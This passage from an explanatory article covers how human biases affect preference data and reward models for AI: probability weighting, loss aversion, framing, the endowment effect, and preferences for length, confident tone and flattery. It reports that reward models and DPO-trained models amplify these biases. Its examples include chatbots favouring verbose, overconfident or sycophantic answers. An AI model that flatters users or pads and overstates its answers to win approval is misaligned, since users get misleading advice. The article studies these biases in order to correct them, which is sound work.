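The same function does not fit all six groups. Four of them included a sure £10. In these groups, the 1992 weights put the mixture slightly below both original options for someone who finds those options equally good, because losing certainty lowers its value so much. In the experiment, people more often ranked the mixture above both. A departure from expected utility therefore remained under ranking, but the standard weighting function describes only part of it.

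More recent research has had the same difficulty. A Caltech summary of a later project by McGranaghan and colleagues reports small but significant common ratio preferences, along with a preference for mixtures. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that no prominent model could explain all of its results, and proposes a new one.

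### Judging AI when the results are uncertain

Probability weighting matters little when an annotator compares two summaries of an article, because she can check both against the source and has no probabilities to weigh. It can matter when she judges a plan, a forecast or a behavior by what might happen as a result. It can also matter when she judges written advice, if she has to imagine someone following it.

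Suppose a coding assistant offers two plans for speeding up a company's software. The first is certain to save 10 hours of work, and the second has a 5% chance of saving 100. These are the numbers from the earlier example, with hours in place of pounds. If annotators weight the 5% chance as 13.2%, they will tend to pick the second plan, although it saves half as much on average. A reward model trained on their choices would learn to score such long shots too highly. Ranking several plans would not correct this if annotators used the same weights.

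Weighting can affect judgments of harm in a similar way. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69 for losses, which gives a 5% chance a weight of about 11%. Suppose a model forecasts a 5% chance that one storm will flood 1,000 homes and a 100% chance that another will flood 70. The expected numbers of flooded homes are 50 and 70. Someone who gave the 5% chance a weight of 11% would treat the first storm like a certain loss of about 110 homes and rank it as more serious.

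The comparison also depends on how often the system will face the same situation. If the coding assistant used each plan 1,000 times, the first would save 10,000 hours and the second about 5,000. An annotator who sees one case may not think about the other 999. Telling her about them might help, but probably not enough. *The Persistence of Common-Ratio Effects in Multiple-Play Decisions* reports that common ratio effects were smaller on average when people considered playing a bet many times, but did not go away. Prompts that encouraged people to think about the long run did not significantly change this.

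A developer who knows the probabilities could ask annotators to judge only the outcomes and then calculate the expected value herself. Rankings would not be enough, because she would also need to know how much better one outcome is than another. For example, knowing that saving 100 hours is better than saving ten does not tell her whether a 5% chance of saving 100 hours is worth taking.

None of these experiments involved AI. They used bets with stated chances and sums of money, whereas an annotator who reads an AI agent's plan may have to guess how likely it is to work. Loomes and Pogrebna cite research suggesting that people treat chances differently when they learn them from experience rather than from a stated percentage. Tversky and Kahneman found the weighting function a reasonably good approximation for chances between 5% and 95%, but warned that people may either greatly overweight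 a very small chance or ignore it. If a plan carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, we cannot tell from the function whether annotators will worry about it too much or too little.

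## Loss aversion and framing

People may also judge an outcome by whether it looks like a gain or a loss. Losing £100 often bothers them more than winning £100 pleases them, a pattern psychologists call loss aversion. Describing the same options in different words can change which outcomes look like losses, and this is one kind of framing effect.

The standard for bets in this section is expected value. It suits small sums and decisions that come up many times, but someone who would really suffer from a loss has a good reason to avoid the loss. The standard for framing is consistency, meaning a person should rank the same options the same way however they are described.

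### Gains and losses from a reference point

In prospect theory, people value an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, rather than by the total it leaves them with. The reference point is often what they already have, but it can also be what they expected. A £500 bonus is a gain to someone who expected nothing and a loss to someone who expected £1,000.

Tversky and Kahneman gave this idea a formula in 1992. If *x* is the change from the reference point, its value is

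v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss.

The numbers are medians for the same 25 students whose choices produced the probability weights. The exponent of 0.88 makes each extra pound count slightly less than the one before, for losses as well as gains. The 2.25 measures loss aversion. For five changes in money, the formula gives these values:

| Change | −£100 | −£50 | £0 | £50 | £150 |
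|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −129.5 | −70.4 | 0 | 31.3 | 82.2 |

The values rise from left to right, as they do for every value function in the theory, so loss aversion can't change the order of sure sums of money. Someone who hates losses still prefers losing £50 to losing £100. Moving the reference point doesn't change this order either. If this person had expected to gain £200, all five results would be disappointing, but £150 would be the least disappointing.

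### When a possible loss changes the order

Suppose someone can take a bet with an even chance of winning £150 or losing £100, or do nothing. The bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = £25, so it should rank first. If she counts losses 2.25 times but otherwise values money linearly and judges the probabilities correctly, the bet's value to her is

0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −37.5.

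Doing nothing has a value of zero, so she ranks it above the bet. If we add the curve and the probability weights from the 1992 study, the bet's value becomes about −24, so her ranking stays the same.

An even chance of winning *G* or losing *L* is better on average than not betting if *G* is greater than *L*. Someone who weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains takes the bet only if *G* is more than 2.25 times *L*. When the ratio of *G* to *L* is between 1 and 2.25, she wrongly ranks the bet below not betting. Ranking the bet among ten others would not help, because loss aversion distorts how she values the loss before she combines it with the gain.

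Tversky and Kahneman found this pattern when students accepted or rejected bets, so it does not depend on asking them for a price. To accept an even chance of losing $25, the median student required an even chance of winning at least $61. The minimum win was $101 for a possible loss of $50, $202 for $100, and $280 for $150.

The students were much less cautious when the same differences involved only gains. In one problem, the first bet offered an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. The second bet could lose $50, and the median student wanted its prize to be $62 higher than the first bet's to make up for the extra $30 loss. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to the amounts, so the first bet paid $50 or $120 and the second paid at least $20. The second bet's worse outcome was still $30 lower, but the median student now wanted its prize to be only $29 higher.

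### Mugs, cash and chocolate

Loss aversion can also affect choices that involve no risk. For *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs, which the bookstore sold for $6, to half of a class of 44 students at Cornell University. The owners marked whether they would sell at each of a series of prices, and the other students marked whether they would buy.

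The researchers gave mugs to students in alternating seats, so owners should have liked the mugs no more than the other students did, and about half the mugs should have changed hands. Only about a fifth of the expected trades took place. The median owner asked for more than twice what the median buyer would pay. The same students had just traded tokens redeemable for a fixed amount of cash, and those trades went almost exactly as expected, so the students seem to have understood the rules.

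This gap could arise because owners don't want to give up their mugs or because buyers don't want to give up their money. To find out, Kahneman and his coauthors ran two more experiments with a third group, the choosers. Choosers started with nothing, and at each price they chose between receiving a mug and receiving that amount of cash. The median values were:

| Participants | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
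|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students at Simon Fraser University | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students at the University of British Columbia | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Sellers and choosers would both leave with either a mug or some cash, but sellers valued the mug at least twice as highly. The choosers' values were closer to the buyers', so most of the gap between sellers and buyers came from the sellers' reluctance to give up the mug.

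Asking people to choose instead of asking them for a price doesn't necessarily avoid loss aversion. At each price, the sellers picked either the mug or the money, just as the choosers did, and the difference was that the sellers already had a mug.

Knetsch had shown the same effect without using money. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler describe his experiment, in which students in one class chose between a mug and a bar of Swiss chocolate, and 56% took the mug. In a second class, everyone received a mug and could swap it for chocolate, and 89% kept the mug. In a third class, everyone started with chocolate, and only 10% swapped it for a mug. Each student made a pairwise choice between two sure things, but the majority's preference depended on which item they started with.

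Owning an item can reverse a person's choice even when her value function is rising, because a swap combines a gain with a loss. Suppose a mug is worth 5 to someone, chocolate is worth 4, and losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. If she has neither, she picks the mug. If she already has the chocolate, swapping would mean a gain of 5 and a loss of 2.25 × 4 = 9, so she keeps the chocolate.

An annotator who compares two new chatbot responses is in the choosers' position, because she starts with neither. This may change if she compares a revision with a first draft. Suppose the revision adds an explanation worth 5 and removes an example worth 4. If she treats the draft as her reference point, she may keep it even though the revision is better. The effect may be weaker for a draft on a screen than for a mug, however. In informal pilot experiments, Kahneman and his coauthors found that the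 effect was more consistent when they handed people the object than when they promised it for later.

### How general is loss aversion?

Some researchers doubt that the mug experiments measure loss aversion. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, suspected that participants misunderstood how to state a value. When they gave participants training and paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, the gap between what buyers would pay for a mug and what sellers would accept disappeared. In a 2011 comment on the paper, Isoni, Loomes and Sugden confirmed this result for mugs but found that the same procedure left a clear gap for lotteries. Misunderstanding may therefore explain some of these gaps, but probably not all.

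According to Wikipedia's *Endowment effect* article, the psychologist David Gal suggests that inertia causes the effect. He argues that people don't value a mug precisely, so neither side has much reason to trade within a range of prices. If a mug seems to be worth between $3 and $7, an owner offered $5 may keep the mug, and a buyer asked for $5 may keep her money.

Inertia could also explain why most students kept the mug or chocolate they already had. It explains the choosers' values less well. Choosers had nothing to keep, so we might expect their values to fall about halfway between the sellers' and the buyers', but in both experiments they were closer to the buyers'. Whichever explanation is right, a choice can depend on what the person already has, so asking for choices instead of prices is not enough to remove this effect.

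Gal and Rucker (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that losses do not generally affect people more than gains do. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) replied in *Moderating Loss Aversion* with data from 17,720 people in five samples. They found loss aversion, but less of it among people who knew more about the subject or had more experience with it.

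Researchers also disagree about how large loss aversion is. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that people weigh losses about 1.96 times as much as gains on average. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2024), in *A meta-analysis of loss aversion in risky contexts*, found a ratio of only 1.31.

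The difference matters for the bet above, which a person turns down only if she weights losses more than 1.5 times as heavily as gains. At a weight of 1.96, the bet is worth −23 and ranks below doing nothing, while at 1.31 it is worth 9.5 and ranks above doing nothing. Even at 1.31, she would turn down a closer bet, such as an even chance of winning £120 or losing £100. Ranking therefore keeps even weak loss aversion, though the weaker it is, the fewer options change order.

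### Labels on one item or on all of them

Whether a framing effect survives ranking depends on what the frame changes. Suppose an annotator reads two summaries under the heading "Written by experienced journalists". If the heading raises her opinion of both equally, it doesn't affect which one she ranks higher. She may also ignore the heading, since Kahneman and Tversky found that people generally disregard what their options have in common.

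Ranking removes the effect of a heading only if the heading affects both summaries equally. "Written for young children" might make a simple summary seem better and a dense one seem worse, which could reverse their order. That reversal is appropriate if the annotator is supposed to consider the audience.

Framing that affects only one item creates an item-specific bias, which survives ranking if it is strong enough. Suppose one chatbot response recommends a treatment and says that 8% of patients die, while another recommends a different treatment and says that 90% survive. The first treatment is slightly better, because 92% of patients survive, but the word "die" may make it seem worse. Ghafouri and colleagues mention this kind of wording as a standard example of a framing effect. A developer could avoid it by giving both figures as survival rates, so that both treatments are framed the same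 way.

### A shared frame that changes the order

Even when two options have the same kind of description, the description can reverse their order if it moves the reference point and one of the options is risky. The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One group of 152 people read about lives saved, and another group of 155 read about deaths:

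| Description | Sure program | Risky program | Chose sure | Chose risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so both groups had the same two programs to choose from. But a large majority preferred the sure program when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and the risky program when they were described as deaths. Both groups made a pairwise choice rather than scoring each program, so ranking did not prevent the reversal.

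We can see how the reference point causes this if we apply the 1992 value function to lives, although Tversky and Kahneman estimated it for money. In the first version, the reference point is that everyone dies, so each survivor is a gain. Saving 200 people has a value of 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of 93, so the sure program has the higher value. In the second version, the reference point is that nobody dies, so each death is a loss. The sure loss of 400 lives has a value of −439, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 has a value of −418, so the risky program has the higher value.

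This reversal comes from the exponent of 0.88, which makes the first 200 lives saved or lost count for more than the next 200. Probability weighting also favors the risky program in the second version, because the 1992 function gives a two-thirds chance of a loss a weight of only about 56%. Loss aversion cannot change which program is preferred, because its factor of 2.25 applies to both programs in the second version and to neither in the first.

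Kahneman and Tversky had found a similar reversal in 1979. They asked one group to imagine having received 1,000 Israeli pounds, then choose between another 500 for sure and an even chance of another 1,000. In this group, 84% took the sure amount. They asked a second group to imagine having received 2,000, then choose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. In this group, 69% took the gamble. Both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for sure and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000.

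People apparently ignored the first payment because both options included it. Ignoring a shared payment moves the reference point, which can change whether people rank a sure sum above a gamble. This differs from ignoring a heading shared by two summaries, which doesn't affect their ranking.

The disease problem has held up well in replications. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated it with 36 samples totaling more than 6,000 people and found the same effect at about half its original size. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, argues that the two versions may not mean the same thing, because people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the sure program more attractive. He found no framing effect when the descriptions specified exact numbers. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016)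 reached the opposite conclusion in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*.

The same problem could arise when annotators compare an AI's plans. Suppose a coding assistant can recover 200 of 600 lost files for certain, or try a method with a one-third chance of recovering them all and a two-thirds chance of recovering none. If annotators split as people did in the disease problem, a reward model trained on descriptions of the files recovered would score the safe plan about 0.94 higher than the risky one, while a model trained on descriptions of the files that stay lost would score it about 1.27 lower. Adding annotators would not remove this framing effect, because they would all read the same description.

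### Wording and ratings of harm

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for framing effects in the harm ratings described earlier, in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar prompts that the same people had rated. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words, and expected one prompt in each of the other four pairs to get a higher harm rating.

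Of 281 pairs of ratings for the equivalent prompts, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, two prompts used different technical terms to ask for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one annotator rated the first 100 and the second 0.

The 16.7% figure does not measure ranking errors, because equivalent prompts should be tied and so have no correct order for the annotator to reverse, however far apart her ratings are. Rewording a prompt could still lead her to rank it incorrectly against a third prompt that is truly more or less harmful, but we cannot tell from this figure how often that happened.

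It also combines two kinds of inconsistency. The reactor prompts had average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so one wording consistently seemed more harmful. Another pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app, once as a security researcher and once as a student of security testing. About 22% of annotators rated these prompts more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3, because the differences went in both directions and mostly canceled out, as random errors would.

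The results for the other four pairs are relevant to ranking because these pairs have an expected order. In one pair, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its students. Ghafouri and colleagues expected the second to seem more harmful because it asks for more private information. Across the four pairs, annotators gave 392 pairs of ratings. In 7.9% of these, they rated the prompt expected to be less harmful as the more harmful one, by more than 15 points. Sorting those ratings would rank the prompts in the same wrong order.

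The 7.9% excludes reversals of 15 points or less. Another 65.1% of the pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other, and some of these were probably in the wrong order too. Only 27.0% were clearly in the expected order, so about 23% of the clear differences were reversed.

Still, we can't attribute these reversals to framing. Ghafouri and colleagues think most came from people who had no real opinion or were not paying attention, which would make them random errors. The averages support this, since they were in the expected order for all four pairs. But one researcher decided what order to expect, and some annotators may have had reasons to disagree with it. The annotators also rated each prompt separately, so some of the reversals might have disappeared if they had compared the prompts directly.

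### Loss aversion in training methods

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) did not test annotators for loss aversion, though the name of their training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), might suggest that they found it. KTO trains a language model on single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, so it does not need pairs. It measures how much more likely the model has become to write each response since training began, and compares this with a reference point based on the model's responses in general.

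Ethayarajh and colleagues also claim more broadly that some older training methods already contain something like loss aversion. One is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairwise choices without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same kind of loss as the earlier Bradley–Terry example, where the loss was 0.31 when the preferred response was one point ahead and 1.31 when it was one point behind. When the two responses are level, the loss is 0.69.

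Ethayarajh and colleagues treat the rejected response as the reference point. Starting from a tie, moving the preferred response one point ahead lowers the loss by 0.38, and moving it one point behind raises the loss by 0.62. A step down therefore changes the loss about 1.6 times as much as a step up, which resembles loss aversion.

This difference comes from the logarithm in the formula and does not depend on the annotators. It would be the same if they all weighed gains and losses equally or chose at random.

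Ethayarajh and colleagues have some evidence that such formulas are useful. They compared two methods that use this kind of formula, DPO and one other, with two that don't. The methods with the formula did at least as well at every model size, although the difference was significant only for the larger models. The researchers suggest that these methods work partly because they reflect human biases, but a formula can also produce a better model for other reasons. KTO, for example, learns little from responses that strongly contradict what the model has already learned, which may protect it from mislabeled data.

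KTO's settings also give little support to the idea that training should imitate loss aversion. Developers can weight desirable and undesirable responses differently, but both weights are 1 by default. After adjusting for the number of examples of each kind, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results when desirable responses counted 1 to 1.5 times as much as undesirable ones, whereas loss aversion would require undesirable responses to count more. They suggest that undesirable responses might deserve more weight in tasks such as preventing toxic language, but this would reflect the task's purpose rather than the annotators' psychology. *SLIME* (2026), a paper on a different training method, describes the weights as a way to handle unbalanced data.

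Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for bets is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text. They also prove that no one can recover these values from pairwise choices alone. Suppose two responses have scores of 2 and 1 and the annotator's reference point is 0, so both are gains. Subtracting 3 from each score gives −1 and −2, which are both losses. The Bradley–Terry model predicts the same choices in either case because the gap is the same, so we can't tell from the choices whether the annotator saw two good responses or two bad ones.

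None of these studies tests annotators for loss aversion directly. To do so, researchers would have to change the reference point while keeping the options the same. They could ask one group of annotators whether a company should keep its current software or try an update with an even chance of saving 150 hours of work or adding 100. A second group would see the same options compared with an older version of the software that takes 100 hours longer than the current one. Keeping the current software would then save 100 hours for certain, and the update would save either 250 hours or none. If many more annotators chose the update in the second group, the possible loss probably deterred the first group.

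## Length and confident tone in judgments of AI responses

Annotators may also prefer a chatbot's response because it is long, sounds confident or agrees with the user. The standard in this section is the response's content, so extra words should raise its rank if they make it more accurate or useful, but not if they only repeat earlier points. A confident tone deserves credit only when the claims are likely to be right.

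Biases from length and confident tone are item-specific, so they remain after ranking if they raise the worse response above the better one. The effect of a confident tone cancels out when two responses are equally confident, but not when one is confident and the other is cautious.

Longer answers tend to do better in both rankings and ratings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), LLM judges ranked answers to medical questions and also scored them against a list of criteria. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average and scored 0.59 points higher. The longer answers may really have been better, so these figures don't measure the size of the bias.

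### Small gaps in preference data

The responses people prefer are often only slightly longer than the ones they reject. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that the chosen texts in a public Anthropic dataset of about 169,000 comparisons averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. These averages probably include the earlier conversation, which is the same for both texts in a comparison, so the 16-character gap comes from the final responses.

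Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, report a similar gap for the same dataset, where preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a dataset of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Bansal and colleagues found no difference in length, though the responses they studied could not be very long.

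A small average gap in length between preferred and rejected responses can come from a small but regular preference for longer ones. If the two responses in every pair differ by 200 characters and annotators pick the longer one 54% of the time, the preferred responses will be 16 characters longer on average.

The preference for longer responses can also be much stronger than average when the lengths differ a lot. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analyzed MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 choices by 227 annotators. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators chose the longer one about 73% of the time.

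### How training enlarges the gap

Park and colleagues used DPO to train language models on the Anthropic and Reddit datasets. The preferred responses in the data were only 5% to 8% longer than the rejected ones, but the trained models wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data.

Training can turn a weak preference into a strong one because it repeatedly rewards the same feature. In DPO, the setting β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose two versions of a response differ only in length, and annotators' choices imply a bonus of *b* for the longer one. If training fits those choices perfectly, it multiplies the odds that the model writes the longer version rather than the shorter one by exp(*b*/β).

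For example, a bonus of 0.2 means that annotators pick the longer version 55% of the time. With β at 0.1, one of the values Park and colleagues used, training multiplies the model's odds of writing the longer version by exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that wrote the two versions equally often before training will then write the longer one 88% of the time. With β at 0.05, it will do so 98% of the time. Park and colleagues found that models trained with a smaller β did write longer responses.

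Ferrara and colleagues tested this kind of amplification with a bias of known size. They ended each response with a signature and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favored certain names. When two responses differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans, the annotators chose the one with the Black-typical name about 67% of the time. After DPO, a small language model signed with Black-typical names 99% of the time, up from 52% before.

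As a model's responses get longer, they also move outside the range of lengths that annotators judged. Someone who prefers 80 tokens to 76 may not want 160, but a dataset of short responses contains little evidence of when she would stop preferring longer ones. In Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, people rated longer responses higher only up to the point where repetition became a problem.

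### When the longer answer is better

A preference for longer responses isn't always a bias, because a response that covers more of the question usually needs more words. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) separates a preference for length from a preference for coverage by comparing different writers. Six LLM judges scored answers against a list of required points. For any one question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a typical correlation between 0.60 and 0.74. But two language models whose answers averaged about 230 and 520 characters had almost the same average scores, 0.875 and 0.868. The judges apparently rewarded answers for covering more points, which longer answers to the same question tended to do.

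The judges in that study had a list of points to check. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that in comparisons of clinical answers, where length was less clearly linked to quality, the preferred answers were systematically longer but not safer. This suggests a bias if safety is the standard, although the longer answers may have been better in other ways.

Researchers can test for bias more directly by changing the length of a response. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three quality levels, labeled excellent, good and intermediate. Practicing lawyers chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. But that answer was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so the lawyers could have been responding to quality, length or both.

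The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker answer in 300 pairs to make it longer, left the excellent answer unchanged, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge the pairs again. For example, a weaker answer that had been 400 words shorter than the excellent one was now about 400 words longer than it. The excellent answer's share of the choices fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang and colleagues estimate what would happen at equal length by assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If *Q* is the excellent answer's advantage from everything except length, and *L* is its advantage from being longer, then

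50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3 and 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7.

Adding the equations gives *Q* = 7.0, and subtracting them gives *L* = 13.3 (with rounding). The excellent answer would therefore win 57.0% of the time at equal length, and about two thirds of its original advantage was associated with length. The estimate of *Q* is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 13.2 percentage points.

We still can't call all of *L* a bias, because a model that has to write more words may add useful analysis, which would give some lawyers a good reason to change their minds. It may also add padding that makes the answer worse, and then the true bias would be larger than it looks. The experiment shows that quality differences explain much less of the lawyers' original choices than the 66.9% suggests, but it can't show exactly how much less.

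*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five LLM judges with two kinds of edits, one that lengthened a response with mostly filler and one that cut a complete response short. A judge that chose by length alone would pick the longer version both times, while one that chose by quality would pick the version without filler in the first case and the complete response in the second. The Claude model came closest to the second pattern. It slightly preferred responses without the filler and picked the complete response over the shortened one 96% of the time.

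Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran a similar test with people. A language model rewrote responses to make them longer, turn them into lists, or add jargon, flattery or vague claims. Rewriting might also change a response in unintended ways, so the model rewrote each result again to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewritten versions. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose a response with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model tended to score it higher (0.36).

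The reward model was trained on data in which these features looked more attractive. When only one of two responses in that data used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Perhaps responses with lists often had better content, and the reward model learned to reward the list itself. If so, a reward model can have a stronger bias than the people whose choices it was trained on. The comparison is only suggestive, because the people who judged the rewrites were not the annotators who labeled the training data, and they saw different prompts.

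### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

Tone can affect whether people notice that a response is wrong. Hosking and colleagues found early evidence of this in 1,500 responses from five language models. The models summarized news articles, described products and explained how to do things. For some responses, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use simple or complex language. For others, they gave no such instruction.

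Separate groups of online workers rated the quality of each response from 1 to 5, rated its assertiveness and complexity, and marked whether it contained various errors. The instructions for marking factual errors told workers to check claims with Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample of the responses carefully themselves. Leaving out responses that refused the task, they found these rates of factual errors:

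| Style of response | Workers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers marked errors in more than half as many cautious responses as the researchers did, but in less than a tenth as many assertive ones. As a result, the workers found the fewest errors in assertive responses and the most in cautious ones, while the researchers found the reverse. Cautious responses may have contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

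Hosking and colleagues checked 300 responses across five styles, about 60 of each, so we can't be sure that assertive responses contained the most errors. The workers' failure to notice those errors is much clearer. The researchers also acknowledge that their own judgments were not strictly unbiased.

The workers rated responses and marked errors rather than choosing between responses, but the mistake would probably affect choices too. Someone who misses an error in an assertive response will give that response too much credit when comparing it with a cautious one. The workers could see two responses at a time, so seeing an alternative was not enough to make them notice the errors.

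More assertive responses also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Good responses may sound more assertive, so this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings. However, responses to the cautious instruction had the lowest average quality ratings, even though the researchers had found fewer factual errors in them.

### A penalty for admitting doubt

The bias toward a confident tone may come more from a dislike of uncertainty than from a liking for emphasis. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that emphatic expressions of certainty in preference data were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), so annotators did not seem to favor them. However, annotators tended to reject texts that expressed uncertainty.

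A reward model in the same study showed a similar pattern, giving plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Training a chatbot with this reward model would therefore mainly teach it to leave out expressions of doubt, rather than to add words such as "definitely".

Whether a preference for a confident tone is a distortion depends on how likely the answer is to be right. Hedging makes a correct answer less useful if there is no reason for doubt, but it makes a wrong answer less misleading. If two responses give the same wrong date for a battle and only one warns that the date may be wrong, the one with the warning should rank higher. In tests of several reward models, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all of them significantly preferred wrong answers without a warning. When a correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy at picking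 it fell by an average of 22.6%.

These recent tests used reward models, so they show that the preference is present after training but not how much of it came from annotators. Cautious answers can also be less informative. To separate the effect of tone from that of informativeness, researchers could show people the same answer with and without a warning, and vary whether the answer is correct.

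### Agreement with the user

People may also favor sycophantic responses, which flatter them or agree with them too readily. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then chose one to continue talking to. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance.

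People who chose this chatbot were especially likely to report that it understood them best, but no more likely to report that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice was therefore reasonable if they wanted pleasant company, but a developer would distort it by treating it as a judgment of which chatbot gave the best advice.

People also favor sycophantic responses when they rate them. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality on average than other responses. Because this preference appears both when people choose between responses and when they rate them, switching methods would probably not remove it.

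Bharadwaj and colleagues, by contrast, found that people judging responses to someone else's opinion chose the more sycophantic version only about half the time, while LLM judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. A typical prompt asked whether modern art was "just lazy" compared with classical techniques. Flattery may work less well on people who read it than on the person being flattered. If so, users who judge their own conversations will favor agreement more than annotators who judge other people's, but the studies differ in too many ways to establish this.

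Agreement is also hard to separate from good support. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that an assistant can be supportive and still offer criticism. A rule that penalized every kind word would therefore remove some of what users reasonably value.

### Estimating the winner at equal length

Developers can leave the choices as they are and correct the scores they calculate from them. Length-controlled scoring estimates how often a chatbot would win if its responses were as long as its rival's.

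Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B 65% of the time when A's response is longer by a certain amount, and 45% of the time when it is shorter by the same amount. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these win rates correspond to gaps of 0.62 and −0.20. Their midpoint, 0.21, gives A a win rate of about 55% at equal length. Each gap is 0.41 from the midpoint, and this distance is the estimated effect of that length difference. In practice, researchers estimate the equal-length gap and the length effect with a regression on many comparisons with varying length differences.

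Correcting for length can change which models look best. Park and colleagues show this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares chatbot responses automatically. At the time, the highest-scoring open models matched strong closed ones on overall win rate but fell well behind after the correction.

A leaderboard can include other features of style in the same regression, such as headings, bold text and lists. For two responses A and B, the gap in the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

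(quality of A − quality of B) + *c*₁ × (difference in length) + *c*₂ × (difference in number of lists) + ...

The regression estimates the chatbots' quality scores together with the effects *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, and the leaderboard ranks the chatbots by the quality scores alone. Including several features matters because long responses often contain more lists, so a regression with only a length term would count part of the effect of lists as an effect of length.

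The correction treats these features as having no value of their own. If chatbot A writes longer responses to difficult questions because it explains them better, the regression may attribute some of that advantage to length and remove it. A chatbot that wins votes through a feature missing from the regression, such as flattery, keeps its advantage. Length-controlled scores therefore reflect wins for any reason other than length, so the chatbot with the highest score may not have the best content.

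Park and colleagues made a similar correction during training by subtracting a small penalty α from the reward for each token. Suppose α is 0.01, the winning response is 50 tokens longer than the losing one, and the model does not yet favor either. The correction attributes 0.5 points of the winner's reward advantage to length, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47 and the model learns less from this choice. If the winner is 50 tokens shorter, the loss rises to 0.97 and the model learns more. The penalty kept responses much closer to their original length. At similar lengths, it also raised the win rate by up to about 20% for dialogue and 15% for summaries, according to an LLM judge.

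### A bias term for each annotator

A fixed penalty treats all annotators alike, although some may care about length more than others. BA-DPO, the method Ferrara and colleagues published in September 2026, estimates a separate bias for each annotator during training. The developer first names a feature, such as being much longer than the other response. If δ is 1 for a response with this feature and 0 for one without it, the chance that annotator *k* prefers A to B is

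P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + θ_k(δ_A − δ_B)))).

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the responses, and θ_k is the annotator's bias toward the feature. If both responses have the feature, or neither does, δ_A − δ_B is zero, so the comparison provides evidence about quality that the bias doesn't affect.

When only one response has the feature, the method adjusts how much the model learns from the choice. Suppose an annotator has a bias of 1 toward long responses, and the model scores the two responses equally. If she picks the long one, her choice gets a weight of 0.27 instead of the usual 0.50, because her bias already explains part of it, and if she picks the short one, it gets 0.73. Training adjusts the model and the biases together, and the developer then keeps only the model.

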